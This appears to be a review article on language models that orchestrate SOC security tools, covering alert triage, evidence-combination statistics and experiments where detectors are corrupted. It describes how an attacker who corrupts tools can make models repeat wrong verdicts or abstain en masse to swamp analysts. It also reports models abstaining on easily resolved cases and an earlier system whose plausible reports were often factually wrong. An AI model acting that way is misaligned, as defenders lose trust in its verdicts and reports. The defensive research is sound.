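# Language models that coordinate security tools: how reliable they are at triage and response when the tools conflict

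## Alerts, tools and automated response in a security operations centre

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks, investigates signs of attack and responds to the attacks it confirms. An alert is a tool's report that some activity matches a suspicious pattern. Alerts can be wrong, so someone has to decide whether to dismiss each one or escalate it to an analyst for a closer look. This first decision is called triage, and the teams that make it are often small. SANS (2025), a training institute that surveys the profession every year, described a baseline SOC as ten full-time staff working around the clock.

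Since 2023 researchers and companies have built systems in which a large language model queries the detection tools of a security operations centre (SOC), combines their outputs and proposes a verdict on each alert: malicious, benign or undecided. A model used this way is called an orchestrator. In some products it also starts the response, for instance by cutting a computer off the network. Whether a SOC can rely on it depends heavily on how it handles cases in which two tools' outputs about the same activity contradict each other. To understand why these cases are hard, one needs to know what each tool can observe and what the ordinary stream of alerts looks like.

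### One alert, from detection to closure

On 10 November 2021 an attacker broke into a database server at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research centre at the University of Illinois. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, reconstructs the attack from the centre's logs. One of the database's user names had no password. The attacker connected at 03:42 and downloaded three files two minutes later. The first alert fired after the download, also at 03:44, when the server scanned 250 outside machines within five seconds.

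That alert came from Zeek, an open-source network monitor that the centre used as an intrusion detection system (IDS). An IDS compares activity, usually network traffic, with a set of rules and raises an alert on a match. It detects little of what happens inside a machine. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on the computer itself, where it records activity, raises its own alerts and can isolate the machine. Yang and colleagues had no access to the centre's endpoint alerts, so their account of the night covers only the network side.

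Both kinds of tool send their output to a security information and event management system (SIEM), which collects logs and alerts in one place. Analysts can search it to see what else happened on the same server at about the same time. On this night the server set off 1,100 alerts in under four hours, while the average machine at the centre produced 0.14 in the same length of time.

Automated tools usually process an alert before a person sees it. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software links the tools and runs fixed procedures, called playbooks, that look up the address, attach the result, open a ticket and perhaps block the sender. In *From Hype to ROI*, Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) place these playbooks and automatic reputation lookups before the human analyst in their model of a SOC. The Illinois centre had a simpler kind of automation, a router that blocks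 addresses when they trigger high-confidence rules. The router stopped the attacker's scan of the centre's internal machines, but the compromised server went on scanning and guessing passwords elsewhere.

At 07:11, nearly three and a half hours after the first alert, an analyst recognised the incident and blocked all traffic to and from the server. This was containment, a response that limits an attack. The analyst acted on the pattern of alerts alone, because outside vendors did not confirm that one of the downloaded files was malicious until about an hour later. Many SOCs get that sort of knowledge from a threat-intelligence feed, a bought or shared list of addresses, domains and files that others have tied to attacks.

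Closing the case took much longer. The SOC shut off outside access to the database service on several servers that evening, but it didn't make a forensic copy of the machine until 23 December. Such delays were common there, and for the 28 attacks with usable dates, the investigation afterwards took 53 days on average. Casoria and colleagues, following the incident-handling guidance of the US standards body NIST, describe the usual steps as triage, analysis, containment, removal of the attacker and recovery, with cases returning to analysis when new evidence appears. Junior analysts follow playbooks in the early steps, and more senior analysts take the cases that need correlation across systems or deep technical work.

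### Why most alerts are harmless

The database break-in produced an unusually large number of alerts for one attack. Between December 2020 and July 2022, the centre's monitor raised 14.4 million alerts, about 25,000 a day. Yang and colleagues could link 1,114 of them, or one in 13,000, to successful attacks, and all but 13 of those came from the break-in. Another attack in the same period, in which an insider used the centre's machines to mine cryptocurrency, produced one alert on a day with 24,921. Of the 14.4 million alerts, 27% recorded failed attacks and 49% recorded legitimate activity. The researchers could not classify the remaining 24%. These figures come from one research centre with an unusually open network and exclude endpoint alerts, so the proportions will differ elsewhere.

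The imbalance between false and real alerts should not differ much, because it follows from how rare intrusions are. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of detection rules, recounts how the researcher Axelsson showed that even an excellent detector yields mostly false alerts when intrusions are very rare. If 100 events in a million are malicious, a detector that flags 99% of malicious events and 1% of harmless ones will flag 99 attacks and 9,999 harmless events, so an alert has about a 1% chance of being real. Cutting the error rate on harmless events tenfold, to 0.1%, raises that chance only to about 9%.

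Poor rules add to the number of alerts, though by less than outsiders tend to assume. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners in seven SOCs. The figure in the title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of false positives among his SOC's alerts, but people have since repeated it as if it were a measurement. The more durable result is the interviewees' own distinction between *false alarms* and *benign triggers*. In a false alarm, the rule misfires. For example, one customer sold drop tables, a kind of folding side table, and every sale set off the alarm for SQL injection, an attack that smuggles commands into a database, because "drop table" is also the command that deletes a table from a database. In a benign trigger, the rule correctly detects activity that the organisation has a legitimate reason to allow. For example, rules that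 look for outdated versions of Java raise many alerts at companies that knowingly keep those versions. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the supposed 99% were benign triggers.

Misfiring rules and benign triggers call for different remedies. An engineer can rewrite a rule that misfires, but resolving a benign trigger requires knowledge that the alert does not contain, such as that a scan was scheduled or that the machine with the weak encryption key is about to be retired. Often nobody has written this down. The most persistent "attacker" in the Illinois data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a SOC member had set up to test the blocking router. Any orchestrator that works only from tool outputs will also lack this knowledge.

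Casoria and colleagues found no standard benchmark for the number of alerts a SOC receives in a day, and the reports they collected range from a few hundred to well over ten thousand. The range is wide partly because "alert" can mean either a raw rule match or a filtered, high-priority case. More recently, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) used December 2025 data from the SOC of a large internet company and reported in *SherAgent* that it received thousands of raw alerts a day, with hundreds still needing a person after filtering. Their abstract puts both numbers about ten times higher. Even the lower figures mean a heavy workload. Analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes for one high-severity alert, so 300 of them would take 50 to 100 hours of labour a day.

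SANS's vendor-sponsored *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) calculates that 4,500 daily alerts at ten minutes each would occupy nearly 94 analysts. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every alert needs a person, which playbooks are meant to prevent. A more informative figure in the same paper, taken from SANS's 2025 survey, is that nearly half of all alerts are never investigated.

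Alert fatigue is the loss of attention and judgement that comes from spending shifts on alerts that turn out not to matter. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) lists the habits it causes: suppressing whole classes of alerts, skimming by severity, and relying too much on the tools' scores. The standard example is the theft of card data from the American retailer Target in 2013. In Alahmadi and colleagues' account, a new detection product caught the malware and one SOC escalated the alert, but a second SOC ignored it. The product could have deleted the file automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off.

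### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Claims about how well people or models triage alerts are based on a few ratios. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 alerts in a day reflect real attacks, and that a system escalates 50 alerts and dismisses the rest.

| | Real attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 16 true positives | 34 false positives | 50 |
| Dismissed | 4 false negatives | 946 true negatives | 950 |
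| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of escalated alerts that were real, here 16 out of 50, or 32%. Recall is the share of real attacks that the system escalated, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.46 in this example. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a system cannot get a high F1 by escalating everything. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, is a poor guide here because the system above scores 96.2%, while one that dismissed every alert would score 98%.

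F1 gives a missed attack the same weight as a wasted investigation, which no SOC would do, so triage studies often also report the false-negative rate (here 4 in 20) and the investigation load (50 in 1,000). Precision and F1 also depend on the mix of cases in the test. If half the alerts were attacks, the same system with the same error rates would have a precision of 96% instead of 32% and an F1 of 0.87 instead of 0.46. Yang and colleagues warn that public benchmark data usually have a far more balanced mix of attacks and benign alerts than a real SOC. The scores also depend on what counted as a positive, because a benign trigger is a correct match to the engineer who wrote the rule but a false positive to the analyst who had to open it.

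### What changes when a language model runs the investigation

A playbook runs the same lookups for every alert of a given type and compares the results with thresholds that an engineer set in advance. A language model cannot replace a playbook on its own, because it takes one prompt and returns one response. It can do so when it runs in a loop, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, a review of 100 papers. The model receives the current state of the case, selects an action, gets the result and selects again, so it chooses each query based on the last result. It can use free text, such as command lines and old tickets, that a fixed procedure would ignore. It also weighs the results against each other without a fixed formula, and it ends by writing a justification.

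Li and colleagues illustrate a single step with an alert that fired because Python, a program that runs scripts, had contacted a malicious address. The investigation had to find where the script came from. The log lacked the record of Python opening the file, so a conventional tracing tool, which follows recorded links from one process to the next, ended at a harmless part of Windows. The model in SherAgent can search the log database only through tool calls. In each call, it fills in a query template to specify which events to look for, and ordinary software runs the query and adds the matching records to the model's input as text. In this case, a command line in the results showed somebody renaming a plain document as a Python script. The model inferred that the script had originally been that document, and further queries led back to a zip archive and the program that had downloaded it.

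The company's earlier system also used a language model, but without the templates. It pulled every field of every record, failed to identify the renaming and searched aimlessly. The system's own reports showed a high success rate, but human auditors could confirm only 64.7% in January 2026, mainly because some reports were plausible but factually wrong. Li and colleagues were promoting a replacement, and they were scoring the search for an attack's origin, which is harder than triage. Still, the audit is a good reason to check the written justification too.

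Human analysts are an imperfect benchmark for triage. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed twelve employees of one working SOC real alerts from their own queue. Their decisions were right in 83% of cases, but correct justifications were rare. The sample is small, but it suggests that experienced staff can reach a right verdict without a sound reason for it. A language model's fluency does not guarantee that its right verdicts have sound reasons either.

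### Summarising, deciding and acting

"The SOC uses AI" can describe very different arrangements. In a SANS (2026) survey of 444 practitioners, 79% reported using AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. The 79% covers both an analyst who pastes a log into a chatbot and a product that isolates laptops unattended. It helps to separate three jobs.

When a model summarises many records in a few paragraphs, it typically errs by omitting a detail or inventing one. Casoria and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants found it harder to repair an inaccurate draft than to write from scratch. The case stays open, however, so a careful reader can still check the records. When a model decides whether to escalate or dismiss an alert, its mistakes can be harder to notice. A wrong escalation takes up some minutes of an analyst's time, but a wrong dismissal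 removes the case from the queue, and normally no one opens it again to find the error.

Acting on an alert changes the organisation's own systems, and a mistake can interrupt its business. SOCs separated this job from their other work long before language models arrived. An analyst at a firm that monitors other companies' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that his team watches and notifies but has no authority to shut down a customer's communications. Products that use language models also differ in how much authority they have to act.

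Automatic action does not require a language model either, or even a correct verdict. The Illinois router handled 44.9% of the alerts in its period without human involvement, using rules that its operators meant to be conservative. By Yang and colleagues' counts, about 39% of those alerts were benign triggers, some of them from security firms that the centre had hired to test its defences. Temporarily blocking a hired tester does little harm, but isolating a production database on evidence of the same quality could stop the work of everyone who depends on it.

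## What it means for security tools to conflict, and how their evidence should be combined

Two security tools conflict when their reports about the same activity cannot both be true. Suppose the EDR software on a finance employee's laptop reports that a program is sending stolen passwords to an outside address, while the network monitor labels the same connection benign. At least one of them is wrong, and the orchestrator has to work out which, or abstain and pass the case to a person. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, 2026) calls this inter-tool conflict. Earlier research mostly studied conflicts between the text given to a language model and what the model learned in training. An orchestrator has learned almost nothing about this particular laptop in training, so its verdict depends on how it reconciles the tools' reports. There are principled ways to do this because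 each tool's error rate can be measured.

### Disagreements that are not conflicts

Many apparent conflicts disappear once an analyst writes out what each tool observed and when. If one course of events could make all the statements true, the tools do not conflict.

Often the tools have observed different things. The EDR reports that a script read the browser's saved passwords, and the network monitor reports an ordinary encrypted upload to a well-known storage service. Both reports would be true if a thief stole the passwords and uploaded them there. Outputs also differ in how specific they are. One of the four detectors in Zhang's experiments can only output "benign" or "anomalous", while the other three name a type of attack. Zhang therefore counts "anomalous" as consistent with every type of attack.

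A missing alert is harder to interpret. If the finance employee is working from home, the office's network monitor may record none of the laptop's traffic, in which case the lack of an alert isn't evidence either way. If the traffic did pass the monitor, the lack of an alert is weak evidence against an attack, because the monitor would probably have detected one. To distinguish these cases, the orchestrator has to check both for alerts and for whether the monitor recorded any traffic from the laptop at the time.

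Intelligence also goes out of date. Suppose a feed lists an address because it hosted malware in March, but by October the hosting company has rented the address to a legitimate business. A monitor that finds nothing wrong in October will conflict with the feed, even though each was right at the time of its judgement. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) measured how often such judgements change. The researchers took 14,423 new files from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines, and had 65 engines rescan them every day for over a year. Only 9% of the files had no label changes between day 50 and the end of the study. Engine updates were the main cause, but about 15% of the changes came between two scans by the same version of the same engine. An orchestrator therefore needs the date of each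 lookup as well as its result.

Two tools that repeat the same source can look like two independent opinions. Suppose that the EDR vendor and the SIEM's reputation lookup both take their list of bad addresses from the same feed. If both flag the laptop's connection and the network monitor labels it benign, the two flags should count as one piece of evidence against the monitor's label. Such sharing is common in the industry. Abrams (2017), in *VirusTotal tips, tricks and myths*, points out that VirusTotal, which most outsiders think of as a scanner, is itself a multidirectional threat-intelligence feed. Zhu and colleagues found groups of engines whose labels were so strongly correlated that users should not treat them as independent. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) reports their conclusion that vendors widely copy each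 other's labels, but questions whether copying is the main cause of the correlation. Whatever the cause, ten matching labels may give a SOC only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

### Honest mistakes and broken tools

In a genuine conflict, at least one tool has made a mistake, but the mistake may be an expected one. A monitor that catches 70% of attacks misses the other 30%, so a single miss doesn't show that it is faulty, and a conflict caused by such a miss is an honest disagreement. A broken or compromised tool no longer has its measured error rate. An attacker may have switched off its rules, an engineer may have misconfigured it, or the network may have changed since the last test. Zhang models all of these causes the same way because the orchestrator receives the same wrong output from each.

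One case is rarely enough to tell which kind of mistake a tool has made. If the EDR raises no alert during a confirmed attack, the attack may be among the 10% it normally misses, or the attacker may have disabled the EDR. A run of cases is more informative. A monitor that catches 70% of attacks would miss three in a row by chance about 3% of the time, and six in a row less than 0.1% of the time. Few SOCs have six confirmed attacks to count, so it is quicker to send a harmless test event that should trigger a rule and check whether it does.

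A tool's own confidence is a poor guide to whether the tool is broken. In Zhang's main tests, the corrupted outputs carried confidence values drawn from the same tool's correct outputs, so the values did not distinguish corrupted outputs from correct ones.

### The finance laptop with numbers

Some hypothetical rates show how much each piece of evidence should count. The base rate, which is the share of events on laptops like this one that are attacks, is 1 in 1,000 before any tool's output is considered. The EDR fires on 90% of attacks and 1% of benign events, and it has fired. The network monitor fires on 70% of attacks and 2% of benign events, and it has not fired, although the traffic passed it. A threat-intelligence lookup matches 50% of attacks and 0.5% of benign events, and it then finds a match.

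Under Bayes' rule, the probability that an event is an attack is the share of attacks among all events that produce the same tool outputs. The calculation is easiest to follow with a million events.

| Events that remain | Attacks | Benign events | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| EDR fires | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| EDR fires, monitor silent | 270 | 9,790 | 2.7% |
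| EDR fires, monitor silent, independent feed matches | 135 | 49 | 73% |

Among events that trigger an EDR alert, eleven are benign for each attack. The monitor stays silent on less than a third of those attacks but on nearly all of the benign events, so treating one alert and one silence as an even chance would overestimate the probability of an attack almost twentyfold.

The same calculation is shorter in odds. The odds of an attack start at 1 to 999, and each output multiplies them by its likelihood ratio, which is its frequency in attacks divided by its frequency in benign events. The ratio is 90 for the EDR alert (90% ÷ 1%), about 0.31 for the monitor's silence (30% ÷ 98%) and 100 for the feed match (50% ÷ 0.5%). The alert therefore outweighs the silence, and it would take four independent silent monitors of this quality to outweigh the alert. If the employee was at home and the monitor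 could not record the traffic, its silence has a ratio of 1, and the probability of an attack would be 8.3% before the feed match and 90% after it.

The jump from 2.7% to 73% assumes that the EDR alert and the feed match are conditionally independent. Among benign events, those that set off the EDR must be no more likely than others to match the feed, and the same must hold among attacks. The tools can still be correlated overall, since good tools all tend to fire on attacks. But if the EDR raises its alerts because of entries in that same feed, every event that sets it off will also match the feed, whether or not it is an attack. The match then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 2.7%.

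Partial overlap also weakens the evidence from a match. If 10% rather than 0.5% of the benign events that trigger the EDR also match the feed, the match raises the probability only to about 12%.

The probability of an attack depends just as much on the base rate. With the same three outputs from independent tools, it would be 22% if one event in 10,000 were an attack, and 97% if one in 100 were. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) considers a site where 20 of a million daily audit records belong to intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 could flag at most one harmless record in 100,000 if two thirds of its alarms were to be real. Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach that rate and still catch most attacks. The EDR and the feed, if independent, come much closer to it together than either does alone, because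 both would flag only one benign event in 20,000.

A base rate that will be combined with a monitor's evidence must come from events that the monitor has not already selected. In the Illinois data that Yang and colleagues analysed, one alert in 13,000 belonged to a successful attack, but that rate covers only events on which the monitor had fired. Multiplying it by the monitor's likelihood ratio would count the monitor's evidence twice.

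### Majority vote and reported confidence

Most tools come without reliable figures for all these rates, so people use simpler rules, such as a majority vote, that don't need them. If three independent tools are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. The rule gives every tool the same weight, so it works well when the tools are about equally accurate, mostly right and independent. On the finance laptop, the vote with the feed match is two to one for an attack, and the probability of an attack is 73%. If the EDR merely repeated the feed, the vote is still two to one, but the probability is 2.7%.

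A majority vote also lets each tool that raises no alert cancel out one that does, which few users of antivirus results accept in practice. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 115 academic papers that relied on VirusTotal. Fifty of them called a file malicious if even one engine flagged it, and only four required at least half of the engines. A threshold of between two and 15 engines worked well on files the researchers already knew to be malicious or harmless, as long as the harmless files did not contain disguised code. Requiring all nine of the engines with the best reputations to agree missed about half of the malware.

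Voting by reported confidence gives more weight to an output with a confidence of 0.95 than to one with 0.6. It assumes that each tool's confidence is calibrated on the SOC's own traffic, meaning that outputs with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Even a tool that has not been compromised can fail to meet this assumption. If engineers calibrated it on data in which half the events were attacks, a reported confidence of 90% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. On the finance laptop, where the base rate is one in 1,000, that would mean a probability of attack below 1%. A compromised tool can attach any confidence to a wrong output, so Zhang advises treating the reported figure as untrusted input.

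### Weights from measured reliability

Measured reliability, the record of how often a tool's outputs have proved right, is a better basis for weights. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, asked how a group with a common goal and unequal abilities should choose between two options. One of their examples was a firm run by the heads of three departments. As Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, restate the result, the best rule is a weighted vote in which a member who is right with probability *p* gets the weight

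ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)),

the natural logarithm of the odds that this member is right. A tool that is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so it takes four of the weaker tools to outvote the stronger one. Take one 95% tool and two 70% tools. A simple majority would be right 89% of the time, which is worse than ignoring the weaker tools altogether. A tool that is right exactly half the time gets no weight, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because its output is evidence for the opposite.

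*Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows that when only two independent tools are available and both are better than chance, the rule always follows the more accurate one. The weaker tool therefore never changes the verdict, but it does change the probability, which matters if the SOC acts only above some threshold.

The proof assumes that the tools are independent, that both answers are equally likely beforehand and that each tool's accuracy is known. Berend and Kontorovich consider only independence truly restrictive, since the base rate can be estimated from data. A security tool also needs two accuracy rates instead of one, because it may be right about 90% of attacks but 99% of benign events. With a base rate and two rates per tool, the rule becomes Bayes' rule in logarithmic form. For the finance laptop, the base rate contributes −6.9, the EDR alert 4.5, the monitor's silence −1.2 and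 the independent feed match 4.6. The sum is 1.0, and any sum above zero means that an attack is more likely than not.

A tool's accuracy usually has to be estimated, and estimates from small samples can be too extreme. A tool that has made no mistakes in 20 test cases has an estimated accuracy of 100% and so an infinite weight, which would let it overrule all the other tools. In one version of his system, Zhang capped the weights at 8, the value for an accuracy of about 99.97%. Berend and Kontorovich also show that when the accuracies are unknown, no single rule is best for all the values they might have. The estimates are especially unreliable in a SOC, because analysts rarely reopen dismissed alerts and so seldom learn which attacks a tool missed.

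### Learning error rates from agreement

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses the same difficulty with medical records. It estimates how often each observer recorded a patient's condition wrongly, without a true answer to check against, from the pattern of agreement between observers.

A simplified case shows why this can work. Three independent tools, A, B and C, have each given a yes or no on thousands of events, and each is equally accurate on attacks and benign events. A and B agree on 86% of the events, A and C on 77%, and B and C on 74%. Two tools agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate of A and B is

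*p*A × *p*B + (1 − *p*A) × (1 − *p*B),

where *p*A and *p*B are their accuracies. The three pairs give three equations with three unknowns. Accuracies of 95% for A, 90% for B and 80% for C satisfy them all, although nobody has checked a single event.

The full method estimates separate error rates for each true answer, using a procedure called expectation–maximisation (EM). *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips that several people labelled for signs such as boredom, describes the steps. EM first estimates the right answer for each case from the labels. It uses those answers to calculate each labeller's error rates, then uses the error rates to weigh the labels and estimate the answers again. It repeats these last two steps until the results settle. The final solution may be better than similar ones without being the best overall.

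Kantchelian and colleagues, in *Better Malware Ground Truth*, used this kind of model to combine antivirus labels for 279,327 files without knowing which were malicious. The model assumes that the engines' errors are independent given a file's true label, but later measurements by Zhu and colleagues contradict this. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes conditional independence as the key assumption of the Dawid–Skene model and as a simplification of reality. If two engines copy from each other, the model rates both as highly accurate because they constantly agree.

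Statistical rules work very well when the tools are uncorrupted and accurate. Zhang collected 300 cases in which four uncorrupted detectors disagreed. Reliability-weighted voting and Dawid–Skene were each right on at least 99% of them, while one small language model abstained on most. The test was easy for the rules because two of the detectors were more than 99.99% accurate on this laboratory traffic.

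### When half the tools are wrong in the same way

In the example of tools A, B and C, accuracies of 5%, 10% and 20% fit the three agreement rates exactly as well as 95%, 90% and 80%. If every tool reversed all its answers, the tools would still agree with each other just as often. Agreement rates can therefore show which tools tend to give the same answers, but not whether those answers are usually right.

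Users of the method settle this with an extra assumption. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) lists the usual ones: every source is right at least half the time, the sources are right at least half the time on average, or one particular source is right at least half the time. Any of these is reasonable for hired workers or doctors, but less safe for security tools, because an attacker gains by making the tools wrong.

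Suppose that a SOC has four tools. A and B are always right, and an attacker has altered C and D so that both report every attack as benign and every benign event as an attack. The two pairs then contradict each other on every event, and the records would look the same if C and D were the accurate pair. The average accuracy is 50% in either case, so Shah and Zhou's averaging condition doesn't help identify the accurate pair, and neither would more data from the same four tools. If the attacker alters B in the same way, assuming that most tools are mostly right would favor the altered tools.

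A large group can tolerate more bad sources than a small one. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) simulated 40 ordinary workers and five experts, then added up to 40 saboteurs. The best methods for combining their answers stayed accurate until saboteurs made up around 35% of the group. Weighted majority voting did worst, and became less accurate than a plain majority vote when saboteurs reached around 30%. In a SOC with four tools, one bad tool makes up 25% of the group and two make up 50%.

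Zhang tested this on 420 cases of laboratory network traffic from 2017, with corrupted tools that all favoured the same wrong answer. With one of the four detectors corrupted throughout, Dawid–Skene was right practically every time and reliability-weighted voting was right 98% of the time. With two corrupted, Dawid–Skene was right 45% of the time and weighted voting 53%, and with three, 0% and 7%. Although two corrupted detectors only tied with the other two, Dawid–Skene rated the corrupted pair as almost perfectly reliable. It did so even though the experiment favoured it by using batches that began and ended exactly with the corruption. When the corrupted pair changed from case to case, Dawid–Skene was right 84% of the time, probably because no two tools were then always wrong together.

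Only evidence from outside the vote can break a tie like this. In theory, one source that is known to be better than chance is enough, which is Shah and Zhou's last condition. In a SOC, the evidence comes from an independent check that a faulty or compromised tool cannot influence. For the finance laptop, the orchestrator could retrieve the raw traffic records and see how much data left the machine and where it went. Zhang's version compares the raw measurements of each connection with past traffic of known type and picks the closest match. Such a check also makes mistakes, so the SOC has to measure its error rate as it would for any tool. The check still works when an attacker tampers with a detector, because the raw records stay intact, but an attacker who disguises the traffic itself can fool both the detectors and a check that relies on the same traffic.

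## What language models do when tools disagree or are wrong

Zhang gave the corrupted tool outputs to both language models and voting rules, and most of the models did worse than the rules. With one of the four detectors corrupted, they often abstained on cases that a simple rule got right. With three corrupted, they repeated the wrong label about half the time. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) found another weakness in models that audit program code. They check a tool's alarms much more often than its reports that nothing is wrong.

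### Four detectors, up to three of them corrupted

Zhang took the cases from a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, a recording of staged attacks on a laboratory network, which fixes errors in the original labels. Each case was a flow, which summarises one network connection in 82 measurements. The detectors had to label each flow as benign or as one of five types of attack, such as a port scan or password guessing. Besides the two nearly perfect classifiers, Zhang used a small decision tree and an anomaly detector. The tree, which stood in for a rule-based IDS, was right on 99.3% of flows, and the anomaly detector was right on 81.3%.

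The language model received a table with each detector's type, training data, output and reported confidence, but none of the 82 measurements. It had to answer with one of the six labels or abstain. The two main models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which have roughly seven and eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and are small enough to run on a laptop. Zhang also ran versions of Qwen with three and 14 billion parameters.

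The corrupted detectors all labelled attacks as benign, and all labelled benign flows as the same randomly chosen type of attack. The sample contained equal numbers of all six labels, so five out of six flows were attacks, and most of the wrong labels marked attacks as benign.

The table shows accuracy, with the follow rate in brackets, for runs in which the same detectors stayed corrupted throughout. Abstentions count as errors. The follow rate is the share of corrupted cases in which the verdict matches the wrong label from the corrupted tools.

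| | None corrupted | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 71% (29%) | 31% (69%) | 0% (100%) |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 100% | 99% (1%) | 45% (55%) | 0% (100%) |
| Reliability-weighted vote | 100% | 98% (2%) | 53% (47%) | 7% (93%) |
| Dawid–Skene | 100% | 100% (0%) | 45% (55%) | 0% (100%) |
| Qwen, direct answer | 100% | 72% (2%) | 29% (19%) | 7% (49%) |
| Llama, direct answer | 97% | 50% (0%) | 16% (7%) | 0% (39%) |
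| Qwen, step by step | 100% | 69% (5%) | 32% (30%) | 13% (56%) |
| Llama, step by step | 99% | 88% (1%) | 35% (19%) | 2% (50%) |

Reliability-weighted voting and Dawid–Skene had an advantage over the models because they used estimates of each detector's accuracy that the models did not get. Confidence-weighted voting had no such advantage, but with one corrupted detector it was right 99% of the time, compared with 72% for Qwen and 50% for Llama when the models answered directly. Most of the models' errors in that condition were abstentions.

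With three corrupted detectors, every method in the table failed, but some failures would do more harm in a SOC than others. The majority vote cannot abstain, and it gave the wrong label every time. The models gave the wrong label in 39% to 49% of cases when they answered directly. When they abstained instead, an analyst would at least have seen the case.

Step-by-step reasoning, in which the model writes out its thinking before it answers, raised Llama's accuracy from 50% to 88% when one detector was corrupted. But when three were corrupted, both models followed the wrong label more often with step-by-step reasoning than when they answered directly.

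### Abstention and the counting of tools

The models also abstained when no tool was corrupted. Llama abstained on 63% of the 300 flows where uncorrupted detectors disagreed, although simple statistical rules resolved these almost perfectly. It was right on practically all of the others, so abstentions accounted for nearly all of its lost accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning lowered its accuracy on these 300 flows from 37% to 23%. Zhang estimates that such an orchestrator would send analysts about 2,400 easily resolved flows for each day of this traffic.

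Zhang tested whether models are more likely to accept a wrong output when it carries a high confidence, by corrupting one detector and setting its reported confidence to values between 0.5 and 0.99. No model adopted the wrong label more often as the confidence rose, and none adopted it in more than 9% of cases. Instead, the models abstained more often. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen abstained on 1% of flows when the wrong output had a confidence of 0.5 and on 13% when it had 0.99. It abstained on 25% to 34% when the wrong outputs carried the detector's usual confidence values, which were close to certainty. The larger Qwen abstained more often at every level. An attacker who controls a single tool might therefore fail to get an attack dismissed but still overwhelm analysts with undecided cases.

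The models' written rationales suggest that this is because they relied on how many tools agreed. When they abstained on corrupted evidence, 94% of the rationales cited conflict between the tools, even where three of the four agreed. When they followed a wrong label, 95% cited the number of tools that agreed on it. Rationales may not reflect how a model reached its verdict, but the verdicts fit this explanation. With one corrupted detector, most of the tools were usually right, and the models gave the right label in 50% to 72% of cases. With three, most were wrong, and the models gave the wrong label in 39% to 49% of cases. The models were somewhat better at accepting a correct majority than at rejecting a false one, but in both conditions their verdicts depended largely on the number of tools that agreed, which an attacker can change.

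### Checking the tools against raw traffic

Zhang's remedy, Conflict-Aware Evidence Verification (CAV), puts ordinary software between the detectors and the language model. The software first counts each detector's vote equally, ignoring reported confidences. Suppose a flow belongs to a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines flood a target with traffic. One classifier labels it DDoS, the anomaly detector labels it anomalous, and two corrupted detectors label it benign. The anomaly detector's vote counts towards DDoS, so the vote is tied two to two.

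At the next step, the conflict gate, the software calculates the conflict as one minus the largest share of support, which is 0.5 here. It sends any flow above 0.25 for verification. A single dissenting detector out of four produces exactly 0.25, so it doesn't trigger verification by itself. The software also sends a flow for verification if the independent check favours a different label from the vote.

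That check compares the flow's measurements with up to 20,000 known flows of each type. For each candidate label, it divides the distance to the nearest flow of any other type by the distance to the nearest flow of the candidate type. A score above 1 means that the nearest known flow is of the candidate type. For example, if the nearest DDoS flow is at a distance of 2 and the nearest flow of any other type is a benign one at 6, DDoS scores 6 ÷ 2 = 3 and benign scores 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33.

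Either a fixed rule or a language model then gives the verdict. The rule takes the two leading labels from the vote and returns the one with the higher score if that score is above 1. Otherwise it abstains. The language model receives the tools' outputs, their measured accuracy, the amount of conflict and the scores in plain words, and is told that agreement between tools is not proof.

CAV uses an equal-weight vote, whereas Zhang's first version used reliability weights. When two detectors stayed corrupted, those weights favoured the corrupted pair so strongly that the true label was among the two leading candidates for only 60% of flows. With equal weights, it was among them for 99.5%. The vote only has to keep the true label among the candidates that CAV then checks.

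The table shows the accuracy of this simpler version when the same detectors stayed corrupted.

| | One corrupted | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAV with the fixed rule | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| CAV with Qwen | 100% | 91% | 87% |
| CAV with Llama | 100% | 90% | 84% |
| Reliability-weighted vote with the check as fifth voter | 100% | 86% | 53% |
| The check alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |

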